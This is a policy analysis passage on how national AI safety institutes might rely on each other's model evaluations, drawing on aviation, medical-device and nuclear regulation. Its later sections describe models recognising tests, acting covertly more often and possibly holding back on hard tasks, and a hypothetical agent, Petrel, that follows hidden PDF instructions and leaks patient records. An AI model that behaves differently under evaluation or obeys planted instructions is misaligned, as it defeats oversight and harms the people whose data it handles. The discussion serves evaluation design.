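If British testing starts on release day, anyone can exploit a flaw for 15 days before the institute reports it. OpenAI and Anthropic launched their newest models on 22 September, two days before Politico reported the request, so a later change of policy couldn't have let the institute test them before release. A two-week delay may do little harm if the model is a modest upgrade that runs on the developer's own computers, but it could do serious harm if the model makes it much easier to attack hospitals, especially if the developer has published the weights.

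Testing second could also help UK AISI. If the Americans shared their logs, British testers could check a few results and spend the rest of their ten days on attacks the Americans had not tried. They might learn more this way than by working alone for 15 days. But the AI Now Institute relayed a report that only the participating companies would see the details of the American review framework. If British testers knew neither the methods nor the results, they would probably repeat much of the Americans' work.

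The Americans can therefore have access first without preventing independent checks, if their review has a deadline, they share what they found, and the developer leaves time for the other checks before release. None of these terms appears in the public accounts of the October reversal.

### Access that can be withdrawn again

Access that depends on lobbying and summits is hard to plan around. Narayan was confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but when reporters asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph credited his lobbying for the White House's decision to reinstate access. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles. Britain had also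 lobbied in June, without success.

Restricting access could also hurt the United States. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), US senators warned that companies and governments might switch to Chinese or other foreign models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones. The senators were thinking mainly of customers, but their argument also applies to regulators, because regulators can test Chinese open models without permission.

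On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise to other governments and called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. Countries that accept the offer would get a well-funded lead authority. But if the United States closed access again, they would lose its evidence on American models at the same time as Britain did. UK AISI would still be useful to them for testing open models and training their staff.

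### Which country a model comes from

An aircraft's state of design is the one with jurisdiction over its designer, not the one where the factory is, so an Airbus assembled in Alabama still counts as European. The same rule works reasonably well for AI if the state of origin means the country with legal power over the organisation that can change the model, though some models still have more than one plausible state of origin.

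Google DeepMind, which signed one of CAISI's testing agreements in May, has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. In October, Reuters described Britain as "not home to any major AI developers", which is true only if a lab is counted as having its parent company's nationality. The American official who gave "because they're American companies" as the reason for the September request seems to have classified labs the same way.

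If DeepMind's London staff trained a model on computers in Finland, Britain could pass a law requiring the lab to hand the model over for testing, while the United States could pressure the parent company to withhold it. Both would have a claim to be the state of origin. Finland's claim would be weaker, because the engineers and their records would be elsewhere. A fourth country could reasonably rely on either Britain or the United States, whichever shared more of its evidence.

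Suppose a Kenyan company downloads an open Chinese model, trains it further on medical data and removes some of its safeguards. In aviation, a supplemental type certificate makes a company that modifies an aircraft responsible for its modification but not for the whole design. By analogy, China would be the state of origin for the original model and Kenya for the changes. Earlier findings about what the original could do would still be useful, though the new training might have added abilities, but findings about its safeguards would no longer apply.

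Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can force others to rely on its findings. But the state of origin may not produce any findings. The American review exempts open-weight models, according to Politico Pro's *Washington’s Fight Over Advanced AI*. A foreign institute might therefore have to run the first government test of an American open-weight model, and it could do so only after the weights were published.

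Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 through three large cloud companies, and customers in the United Arab Emirates can use it, according to tbreak. If one of those companies ran the model in an Emirati data centre, the UAE could order the data centre to stop running it. But hosting a copy would not make the UAE the state of origin, because it would have no authority over the engineers in California who could explain or retrain the model.

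The June export controls did not depend on server location either. By Anthropic's account, they applied to a British engineer in San Francisco but not to an American in London. Server location matters more for deciding whether a finding applies, because a company can run different versions or filters in different regions. A relying authority should ask which service the lead authority tested and whether local customers get the same one.

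## What duplicated review costs and what it catches

An institute with access to a model still has to decide whether to repeat tests that another institute has run. A second review takes money, time and skilled staff, but it may catch a flaw the first missed. The best figures on cost come from aviation, where manufacturers pay for validation and complain about delays. AI institutes publish their budgets but rarely the cost of a single evaluation.

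### Fees, delays and extra questions

Since January 2026, EASA has charged €2.38 million per year of work for full certification of a new aircraft of 55 to 150 tonnes, a range that includes the 737 MAX. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets this fee. It also recognises that validating a foreign certificate takes less work and allows different fees under agreements with other countries, so an American manufacturer may pay less. For work without a flat fee, EASA charges €347 an hour. At that rate, the 150,000 hours Canada spent certifying the Airbus A220 would cost about €52 million.

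Delay can cost a manufacturer more than the fees. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2024) describes an American company that applied in 2012 for both an FAA certificate and validation abroad. The FAA approved the aircraft in 2018. Although the two authorities had worked in parallel, the foreign one took another 15 months, and the company had to pay penalties for late deliveries. The company blamed staff turnover at the foreign authority and disagreements over rules that the two countries had already harmonised.

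The length of a review depends mostly on how risky the product is. US agreements with the EU, Brazil, China and Japan give the validating authority 15 to 45 working days to approve a lower-risk product, with minimal technical review. They set no deadline for the detailed review of a new design. EASA charges by the year, so a slower review costs the manufacturer more.

GAO interviewed 14 manufacturers and trade groups, and 12 said foreign authorities had trusted the FAA less since the MAX crashes and now asked for more data. Many of the new questions were about how pilots use the controls and react in abnormal situations. Boeing and the FAA had made their worst mistakes on the MAX in these areas, so the authorities seem to have learned the right lesson.

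Some requests were harder to justify. An engine manufacturer told GAO that a foreign authority had demanded technical data on parts of the design where the two countries' rules were the same. The company believed these requests went beyond the agreed work plan but handed over the data to protect the aircraft's schedule. Eleven of the 14 said some authorities asked for information partly to learn about new technology.

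GAO heard mainly from the companies that bear these costs and could describe them, and EASA declined to take part. The FAA's data systems didn't record how many requests foreign authorities made, so the FAA could not say whether those requests had made any aircraft safer.

AI developers could also face conflicting demands. One institute might ask a developer to block a type of cybersecurity question that another wants defenders to be able to ask. Thurnherr argues that if institutes agree on more of their methods and standards, companies can work on safety measures instead of reconciling different requests.

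### Scarce staff and more secrets to protect

Officials from two aviation authorities told GAO that they often had more validation applications than they could review at once. After the crashes, Patrick Ky of EASA said that "we don't want to recertify all the US products", of which there were hundreds, and that his agency lacked the resources to do so. Australian Aviation's *Building Safe Airplanes* reported his remark alongside an estimate by Daniel Elwell, then a senior FAA official, that the FAA's certification office would need 10,000 more people and another $1.8 billion to stop delegating work to manufacturers. The office had 1,300 employees and a budget of $239 million. If the lead authority cannot afford to do all the work itself, relying authorities are unlikely to repeat it.

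AI institutes are short of staff too. If a British biologist spends two weeks repeating an American test, she can't spend those weeks on a model that nobody has tested.

A second review also gives more people access to sensitive material. Thurnherr points out that a detailed evaluation method can show how to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, so a leak would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Leaked test questions would also make later scores less trustworthy. The model itself is more secure if the second institute tests it on the developer's own computers, because its weights stay there.

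The FAA and EASA had long wanted to reduce these costs. On 24 August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, they signed an update of their 2016 plan to reduce validation work. They aimed to cut the time and cost of this work to 20% of the 2011 level by 2022, according to EASA (2018), and to maintain their confidence in each other by auditing a sample of approvals afterwards. They signed a successor, EASA's *Bilateral Enhancement Roadmap (BER)* (2023), in February 2023. In a separate letter about small aeroplanes and helicopters, they cited their limited resources as a reason for simplifying the validation of low-risk projects.

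### Flaws that a second authority found

Foreign reviewers have improved American aircraft several times. David Davies, the British authority's chief test pilot, persuaded Boeing to make the tail fin of the 707 three feet taller. Boeing also modified the aircraft it had already built, so passengers in countries that had done no review of their own benefited too.

In the 1980s, the European authorities disagreed with the FAA about the upper deck floor of the 747-400. The FAA had let Boeing keep an older standard for the floor, although the flight control cables ran through it. Aircraft registered in Europe got a stronger floor. In the 1990s, European pressure led Boeing to redesign the 737's overwing emergency exits so that they swung outwards. Previously, passengers had to lift the hatch out of the way.

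The 737 case also shows how a commercial rival can use a second review. Australian Aviation reports that Airbus lobbied the European authorities not to let the 737 benefit from older standards, or to consider applying the same lower standards to its own A320. Airbus may have been right about safety, but it also wanted to remove a competitor's advantage. A foreign institute that tests American AI models could face similar lobbying from developers in its own country.

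These cases don't show how often a second review finds something, because people remember changes like the taller fin and forget the validations that changed nothing. EASA found the wiring fault when it re-examined the MAX, but it put far more effort into that review than into an ordinary validation.

### The chance that two reviewers miss the same flaw

Suppose that two institutes test a model and that each would miss a serious flaw with probability p. If their misses were independent, both would miss it with probability p². In practice, a flaw that one institute finds hard to see is often hard for the other to see too. The correlation r measures how closely their misses go together, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when the institutes always miss the same flaws. The chance that both miss is:

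p² + r·p(1 − p)

If p is 0.2, both institutes miss 4% of serious flaws at r = 0, 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1. In the last case, the second institute catches no serious flaws that the first missed. All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative, since nobody knows the true values for AI institutes.

The second institute is less useful than one would expect from its overall detection rate. It catches 80% of all serious flaws, but at r = 0.5 it catches only 40% of those the first institute missed, which are the ones a relying government needs it to catch.

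Aviation offers rough evidence that r can be high. The FAA, EASA, Transport Canada and Brazil's ANAC all approved the original Boeing 737 MAX, and all four started from Boeing's description of the aircraft. If each had a 20% chance of missing the flaw in MCAS and they had worked independently, all four would have missed it only once in 625 times. The flaw may have been harder to find than the 20% figure assumes, and one case chosen because it went wrong can't settle whether r is high.

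Institutes are likely to miss the same flaws in a model when they depend on the same things:

- **Test sets.** A faulty puzzle, like the one with the wrong file name in the Network's July 2025 exercise, misleads every institute that uses it.
- **Tools.** Institutes that all use Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, also share its bugs.
- **Company information.** If a developer forgets to mention that its model can use a web browser, neither institute may think of testing what the model does with one.

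Shared rules can have the same effect. The FAA has proposed bringing its certification rules closer to Europe's because the differences add time and complexity, according to Air Data News' *FAA proposes certification changes aligned with Europe to speed aircraft approvals*. Manufacturers would welcome this, since 13 of the 14 that GAO interviewed said the rules had diverged. But if the two authorities copy each other's rules, they lose a chance to notice a bad rule.

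Institutes could estimate r by testing models with planted flaws. A developer could prepare 50 test models with one hidden weakness each and give them to two institutes separately. If each institute missed ten, they would have about two misses in common if their errors were independent, and about six if r were 0.5. The weaknesses would have to resemble real ones, which is difficult, but even a rough estimate would be better than assuming that institutes from different countries make independent errors.

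### When a second review is worth its cost

A government should repeat a review if the harm it can expect to prevent is greater than the cost:

chance of a flaw × fall in the chance of missing it × loss > cost of the second review

Suppose that 5% of models have a serious flaw and r is 0.5. The second review lowers the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 12%. It therefore catches a flaw that the first review missed in 0.4% of models (0.05 × 0.08), so it is worth doing only if the loss from a missed flaw is more than 250 times the cost of the review.

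| Correlation (r) | Chance that both miss the flaw | Share of the first institute's misses that the second catches | Loss needed to justify the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 125 times the cost |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 250 times the cost |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 8% | 1,250 times the cost |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | No loss is large enough |

If a second evaluation costs £200,000, including the developer's time and any delay, the government should pay for it at r = 0.5 only if the flaw could do more than £50 million of damage. A model that helped criminals shut down a group of hospitals might do that much damage, but one that sometimes gave the wrong train times would not.

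The rule assumes that someone acts on the second institute's findings. If developers fixed only half of the reported flaws, the loss would have to be 500 times the cost.

Leaks can also reverse the result. At r = 0.5, the second review prevents the loss in 0.4% of cases. If involving another institute created a more than 0.4% chance of an equally damaging leak, the second review would do more harm than good, even if it were free.

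The money might also achieve more at the lead authority. If the same £200,000 would let the authority cut its miss rate from 20% to 10%, that would be better than adding a second reviewer at r = 0.5, which would cut the combined miss rate only to 12%. This is a good argument for lending staff to an overstretched lead authority, but not to a captured one.

Governments are likely to check too little if each considers only its own citizens. Suppose a flaw would cost each of ten countries 50 times the price of a second review. Together they would lose 500 times the price, so at r = 0.5 the review is worthwhile, but no country would pay for it alone. They would do better to split the bill and share the result.

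### More reviewers, more false alarms

Reviewers also object to some safe models. If each of two institutes objects to 10% of safe models, their errors are independent, and either one can block a release, 19% of safe models will be blocked (1 − 0.9²). With ten institutes, it would be 65%.

If 50 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, the first institute misses ten of them and the second catches four of those ten, again at r = 0.5. The first institute also wrongly blocks 95 of the 950 safe models, and the second wrongly blocks about 86 more. The second review therefore adds about 21 false alarms for each extra flaw it catches. That may still be worthwhile if the flaw could kill people and a false alarm delays a product by a week, but it would be far too many if every false alarm kept a useful model off the market for good.

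Governments can avoid much of this burden by letting the second institute request a re-examination without giving it a veto. The two institutes could then compare logs and rerun the disputed test together, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did to trace the difference in their maths scores. A false alarm would mean a delay of a few days, as long as the developer had agreed to wait.

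### One audit for five countries

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a company that makes heart monitors for several countries can have a single factory audit instead of one from each country's regulator. Drug manufacturers faced repeated inspections before the US and the EU began accepting each other's. DNV's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* explains that the single audit covers the international quality standard for device makers and the specific rules of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The programme grew out of a working group that the regulators' international forum formed in 2012, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

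Auditors carried out 31,426 of these audits between January 2018 and May 2025, and 7,357 sites were taking part, according to IMDRF (2026). If all five countries had audited each site separately, the same coverage would have taken about 157,000 audits. The saving is probably smaller than that implies, because not every company sells in all five countries. In a 2024 Japanese survey, at least two-thirds of respondents saw a cost benefit, though the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 40 people.

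The regulators share the audit report, but each makes its own decision. BSI's *MDSAP*, a leaflet from the pilot phase, says that Australia's regulator treats the report as part of its evidence and that Brazil's uses it as an input to its own assessments before and after a device goes on sale.

The system's weakness is that nobody checks the factory a second time. If the auditor misses a contaminated production line, all five regulators miss it too, so r is 1 for this part of their work. DNV and BSI are private companies that sell their audits to the manufacturers, which gives them a reason not to be too strict. The regulators accept these risks when checking how a factory is run, but each still makes its own decision about the device.

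### Joint reviews of a reactor

American and Canadian nuclear regulators cooperate more closely but on far fewer products. In 2019, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) agreed to work together on reviewing new types of reactor. In September 2022, they signed a charter for the BWRX-300, a small GE-Hitachi reactor that had drawn interest from power companies in both countries. According to the CNSC, the two regulators wanted to reduce duplicated work, use third-party checks jointly and draw on each other's analysis, while each followed its own national law.

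Staff from both regulators started with a limited question in 2023, when they reviewed a GE-Hitachi paper on the steel and concrete structure that would contain the reactor and wrote one report on it. The company then submitted a more formal document, which the regulators also reviewed jointly, according to the NRC. They also examined the company's overall safety strategy. The CNSC found the proposals generally consistent with Canadian rules but identified areas that needed more work, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

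Each regulator still made its own decision. The joint reports supported the CNSC's own review of an application to build the reactor in Ontario. The American Nuclear Society's *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too* describes similar joint reports on other designs, including a report on a molten salt reactor, which each regulator can use in its own licensing process. The agreement, which now includes Britain's nuclear regulator, allows each regulator to consider the others' results but doesn't require it.

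A joint review costs more than a shared audit because two teams read the documents, but an American engineer can notice something that a Canadian one missed. Both teams still depend on the same company's documents, and they may talk each other out of a good objection. AI institutes that tried a joint review could make that less likely by having each team write down its questions before it sees the other's.

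### Which parts of an AI evaluation to share

Institutes save the most by sharing work that is expensive to repeat and unlikely to turn out differently the second time. The closest equivalent to a factory audit is a check of how a developer protects its models, reports incidents and tracks versions. One team could do this check for all the institutes. One institute could also confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested, and share the record with the others.

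Large standard benchmarks are also good candidates for sharing, provided that a second institute reruns a small sample to catch mistakes in the scoring. Studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers are slow and expensive, so two institutes might each recruit half of the volunteers. They would pay for one large study instead of two, and if the two halves gave very different results, they would know something had gone wrong.

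The search for dangerous abilities is more worth repeating, because the result depends so much on elicitation. The second institute should use its own prompts and some of its own questions. Attacks on safeguards are worth repeating for a similar reason. If the first team spent a week failing to get past a filter, a second team with different ideas might get past it in an afternoon. Thurnherr argues more generally that duplication can be valuable in a young field, and that several institutes should scrutinise some results and methods so that they don't all depend on one approach.

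Suppose these repeated parts account for £80,000 of the £200,000 evaluation. If the second institute does only those and r stays at 0.5, the loss needed to justify its work falls from £50 million to £20 million. Sharing the rest might make the institutes more alike and push r up to 0.7. The loss would then have to be about £33 million, still well below the £50 million needed to justify a full repeat.

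Each government should make its own judgement of the risk, as the nuclear regulators do. This takes a few officials who know local conditions, and it needs no extra access to the model.

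## When reliance should be limited, suspended or restored

Institutes that use one another's evaluations need a way to stop relying on them when something goes wrong. An authority that withdraws too little reliance leaves people exposed to a danger it already suspects, but one that withdraws too much has to repeat work it lacks the resources to do or make decisions without evidence. After the second 737 MAX crash, foreign authorities grounded that model and went on accepting most of the FAA's other work. Whether a similarly narrow response makes sense for an AI finding depends on why the finding failed.

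### Matching the response to the cause

An authority can stop relying on a single finding, on all findings about one product, on findings about one type of risk, or on everything the lead authority issues.

| What went wrong | What to stop relying on | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| A finding was wrong | That finding | The same method produced other findings |
| The process was faulty | Findings on that type of risk | Poor staffing or management affects every team |
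| The developer withheld information | Findings on that product | Findings on its other products also depend on its word |
| The lead authority withheld information | Its findings on that product | It did so deliberately |
| The product changed | Findings that depend on the changed part | The lead authority knew and warned nobody |
| Officials put pressure on the lead authority | Findings the pressure could have affected | The same officials control its staff or budget |

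The best argument for a narrow response to a lead authority's mistake is that the authority should be able to admit it. If every other government stops trusting the authority after one error, its staff have a strong reason to hide the next one. A broad withdrawal of reliance also discards good evidence. For example, a mistake in a biology test is a poor reason to ignore a sound cyber test by a different team.

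The argument for a wide response is that relying authorities see only the mistakes that come to light. Suppose nine institutes in ten are careful and get 2% of their findings wrong, while the tenth is careless and gets 20% wrong. A government relies on one of them without knowing which sort it is. If it checks one finding at random and the finding is wrong, the chance that the institute is careless rises from 10% to 53%:

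(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.53

If the government then checks ten more findings and all are right, the chance falls to about 13%. Incidents aren't random checks and the percentages are invented, but the example suggests a compromise in which the government suspends reliance only on the findings it has a specific reason to doubt, while it checks a wider sample of the institute's work.

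If political pressure affects only which findings the lead authority publishes, a relying authority can keep using the published measurements but can no longer treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

### Clauses that let an authority act quickly

The 2008 aviation agreement between the United States and the EU requires each side to accept the other's findings, but it provides several ways out of that obligation. The terms are in the FAA's working copy of the text, *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*.

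If one side requests information that the other's aviation authority has about accidents and incidents, the other must provide it "in a timely manner". The authorities must also help each other gain "unimpeded access" to the companies they regulate.

**Urgent measures.** Either side may take "all appropriate and immediate measures necessary to eliminate or minimize any derogation of safety" without the other's consent, but must inform the other within 15 days of doing so.

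If the two sides disagree about a finding, they must start consultations within 45 days of a request. If the consultations fail, either side can suspend its acceptance of the disputed findings by giving written notice with reasons. The suspension takes effect 30 days after the notice, and the two sides can lift it immediately by exchanging letters.

Either side can end the whole agreement, or just one of its annexes, with 60 days' notice and without giving a reason.

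A suspension does not affect findings that the other authority made before it took effect. Suspending reliance would therefore not have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had approved two years before the groundings. Only the clause on urgent measures works fast enough in an emergency and applies to products already in use. An AI agreement would need a suspension clause that also covers past findings, because a government usually discovers that a report is wrong after accepting it.

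The aviation agreement does not specify when an urgent measure must end. The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, is stricter. Its Article 5.7 lets a country restrict a product provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The country must then "seek to obtain the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of risk" and review the restriction "within a reasonable period of time". That period is vague, but the duty to seek evidence makes it harder for a government to leave a temporary restriction in place for years. An AI agreement could allow immediate restrictions but require a review within, say, 60 days.

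### The threat to Canadian-built aircraft

Governments can also threaten to withdraw approval for reasons that have little to do with safety. On 29 January 2026, President Trump said the United States would decertify all aircraft made in Canada and impose a 50% tariff on them. He accused Canada of "wrongfully, illegally" refusing to certify Gulfstream business jets, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). Gulfstream is American, and its main rival is Bombardier of Montreal.

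Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* reported that the United States had 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service and that it was unclear how a president could decertify them, since decertification is the FAA's job. White House officials later said Trump's decertification threat applied only to new aircraft.

John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that Transport Canada was worried about fuel freezing in Gulfstream's jets in very cold conditions. The FAA had certified the jets and let Gulfstream deal with icing later. The company had until the end of 2026 to prove that the fuel system in its two newest models, the G700 and G800, worked properly where ice might form.

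The complaint about Canada had some basis, because EASA had already certified the G800 in April 2025. But Trump's later claim that Canada had withheld certification for ten years was wrong, since the FAA did not certify the oldest of the four models until 2018.

Transport Canada certified all four Gulfstream models in February, less than a month after Trump's tariff threat. Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat* reported that the transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied getting involved in certification and said the applications had been "at various stages". Richard Leblanc, a governance professor at York University, wanted the department to explain the timing and asked whether something was now being certified that had been "less than adequate earlier".

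The United States did not carry out the decertification or the tariff, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says Canada's Bombardier cannot sell in US unless it builds there* (2026). In September, Trump threatened to bar Bombardier from selling in the United States unless it manufactured there. He dropped that threat in October, citing the company's workers in Kansas, according to The Canadian Press' *‘We’re not hurting them’* (2026).

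The timing suggests that the January threat at least hurried Transport Canada, though it doesn't prove that the department lowered its standards. Canada was the relying authority for these jets, so the threat put pressure on the second review. A third country that had treated Canada's approval as an independent second opinion should now ask how Canada resolved the icing question. It has no comparable reason to doubt Canada's findings on Airbus A220 engines, for example.

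Gradek told the Associated Press that decertifying aircraft for trade reasons would be unprecedented (*Canada approves latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*, 2026). Doing so would also make real safety warnings less useful. When China grounded the MAX in 2019, other authorities could assume that it was worried about crashes. If groundings were sometimes about tariffs, authorities would have to work out the motive before deciding whether to follow. A government with a trade grievance should use a tariff or a formal dispute, because nobody will mistake either for a safety finding.

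A government that stops accepting CAISI's findings in retaliation for export controls should admit that it is retaliating. Fear of leaks is a better reason to limit cooperation, but it justifies sending CAISI less information, not ignoring its findings.

### How long an AI evaluation stays valid

New York City accepts a bias audit of AI hiring software as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether language models stay the same for that long. Facchini asked models from five providers to decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and ran the test in September 2025, again a year later, and once more five weeks after that.

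Only one of the four models in the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but the average gap had fallen from about €17,000 to €13,000. All the newer models also favoured elite founders, by widely varying amounts. The general finding that these models favour elite graduates had therefore held up much better than the exact figures.

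When Facchini retested six models after five weeks, three showed no clear change and one had clearly changed. A fifth seemed to change, but the result did not hold up under stricter analysis. Google had replaced the sixth with a newer version. Requests for the old name went to the new model, and nothing in its answers revealed the switch. Facchini repeated each test only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The study measured bias, and dangerous abilities may change at a different rate.

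Developers don't promise much stability in their models. Facchini found that they gave between zero and six months' notice before retiring a model, and less than their own policies stated in both cases he or she could check. Even a developer that promises never to change a model's weights may change the safety filters around it. A relying authority should therefore ask the developer to confirm regularly that nothing relevant has changed, instead of assuming that a report remains valid for a year.

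A change doesn't have to invalidate a whole report. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes recording which configuration each piece of evidence covers, when it expires and what it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Srivastava hasn't tested whether this improves decisions, but the idea is easy to apply:

| What changed | What to test again | What can usually stand |
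|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Everything, starting with the most dangerous abilities | Little beyond a rough expectation |
| The agent can now use a web browser | What it can do with tools, and whether it obeys malicious web pages | Tests of knowledge without tools |
| A new safety filter | Attacks on the safeguards | Abilities measured with safeguards off |
| Users can buy much more computing per task | Claims that the model can't do something | Tasks it has already completed |
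| Someone publishes a new way around safeguards | Attacks on the safeguards | Abilities measured with safeguards off |

In the last row the product hasn't changed at all, but the finding about its safeguards is still out of date.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. Auditors could examine its management once or twice a year, review each major release when it happens, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically and continuously. The least demanding way for a relying authority to do this would be to ask the model the same few questions every week. If the answers suddenly changed, the authority would have reason to ask the developer what had happened, though the change wouldn't show that the model had become dangerous.

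### When a model could tell it was being tested

An accepted result can also lose value because of what researchers later learn about the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often recognise an evaluation. Recognition alone doesn't make a result wrong, since a model may notice a test and behave as usual. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, therefore separates the question of whether a model detects a test from whether it behaves differently as a result.

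There is evidence that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

A relying authority that learns a model can recognise tests doesn't have to reopen every old report. Any task the model completed still shows what it can do. But if the model refused to write malware, or never tried to deceive its user, the authority now knows only that it behaved well in a test it may have recognised. Failures on difficult tasks are also worth rechecking, because the model might have held back.

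The relying authority could start with the most obviously artificial tests. EvalDetectBench measures how easily models recognise a particular benchmark, and it works with any evaluation compatible with Inspect, the British institute's software. If models nearly always recognise an old test, the problem affects every institute that used it, including the relying authority. This justifies suspending that type of finding from all of them, but it is a poor reason to single out the lead authority unless its testers saw signs of recognition and left them out of the report.

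### An accepted report and a later incident

Suppose the Canadian institute accepts a British report on Petrel, an invented AI agent that reads documents and sends emails for medical clinics. The British testers hid malicious instructions in emails 400 times, and Petrel followed the instructions twice, or 0.5% of the time. Two months later, a clinic in Toronto discovers that Petrel has followed an instruction hidden in a PDF and sent 3,000 patient records to a stranger.

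This incident alone doesn't prove the report wrong. If criminals had tried the trick 10,000 times across the country, a 0.5% success rate would give them about 50 successes. The Canadian institute therefore copies the clinic's set-up and hides instructions in 50 PDFs. Petrel follows the instructions in nine of them, and that 18% rate is far too high to be bad luck.

The institute should restrict Petrel before it knows the cause of the incident. On the first day, it advises clinics to require staff approval before Petrel sends attachments outside the clinic. If clinics ignore the advice, it asks the health regulator to order the change. Petrel can keep booking appointments, because nothing suggests that this is dangerous. If the incident had involved help with a biological weapon, a much broader restriction would be sensible until the institute knew more.

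The Canadians ask the British institute for its logs, the exact version and settings it tested, and the places where it hid the instructions. They also ask whether the developer influenced the choice of tests and whether anyone removed a result from the report. The developer has to explain what it has changed since the British test and keep the old version available, because nobody can tell without it whether an update caused the problem. Both have a week to respond. If the developer refuses without good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference. Here, that would mean assuming that every Petrel customer has the same problem.

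The Canadians then test the old version on the same 50 PDFs, and it obeys the instructions in eight of them, so the update was not the cause. According to the British logs, the testers used only emails, so the 0.5% figure was accurate for emails but was little evidence about documents.

The Canadian institute should therefore suspend its reliance on British findings about how agents that read documents handle hidden instructions, including agents from other developers. It can keep using British cyber and biology results while it checks a sample of them. It also has to examine its own review of the report. If the report showed that the tests covered only emails, the Canadian reviewers should have noticed before accepting it.

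If the old version of Petrel had not followed the instructions in any of the PDFs, the British report might have been right about that version, and only findings on the updated one would be in doubt. If the British testers had found the problem with PDFs and a minister had removed it from the report, the Canadians would have reason to doubt every reassuring British finding that the minister could have influenced.

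**What to publish.** Within two days, the Canadian institute publishes a short notice naming the finding it no longer relies on and explaining what clinics should do. It shows the British institute a draft but doesn't give it a veto. It withholds the wording of the attack until the developer has fixed the fault. Once it knows the cause, it publishes a fuller account with a list of the Canadian decisions that relied on the report. If the British institute had turned out to be right, the Canadian institute would have to publish an equally prominent correction.

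### Conditions for restoring reliance

The Canadian institute has to decide separately when to trust Petrel and when to trust the British tests again, because improving Petrel doesn't fix flaws in the tests.

Petrel's developer fixes the fault, and the institute tries new attacks that the developer hasn't seen. Fifty failed attacks would not be enough, since the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If 300 attacks all failed, the institute could rule out a success rate above about 1%, at least for attacks of that kind. It could then let clinics drop the approval step.

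The fix might stop working after the next update, so the institute should keep checking it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for stationing evaluators with developers continuously, partly to verify that corrections keep working. The American nuclear regulator has at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. The paper admits that stationing evaluators this way takes more staff time and that they may become too close to the company. For a fault like Petrel's, automatically rerunning the 300 attacks after every update would give much of the benefit at far lower cost, as long as the institute replaced some of the attacks each time.

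The Canadians should rely on British findings about agents again only after the British institute has added documents to its tests and reviewed earlier reports with the same gap. They should also first finish checking their sample of the institute's other work. They could then accept new findings on agents if the institute includes the logs, and drop that condition after several reports hold up. They need to set a review date when the suspension begins, since busy staff may otherwise leave it in place long after the reason for it has gone.

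Political pressure is much harder to put right, because even many accurate tests wouldn't show that ministers had stopped removing results they disliked. Before restoring reliance, the relying authority would need to see a change in who can block publication, preferably in law, and then at least one published finding that the government had good reason to dislike.
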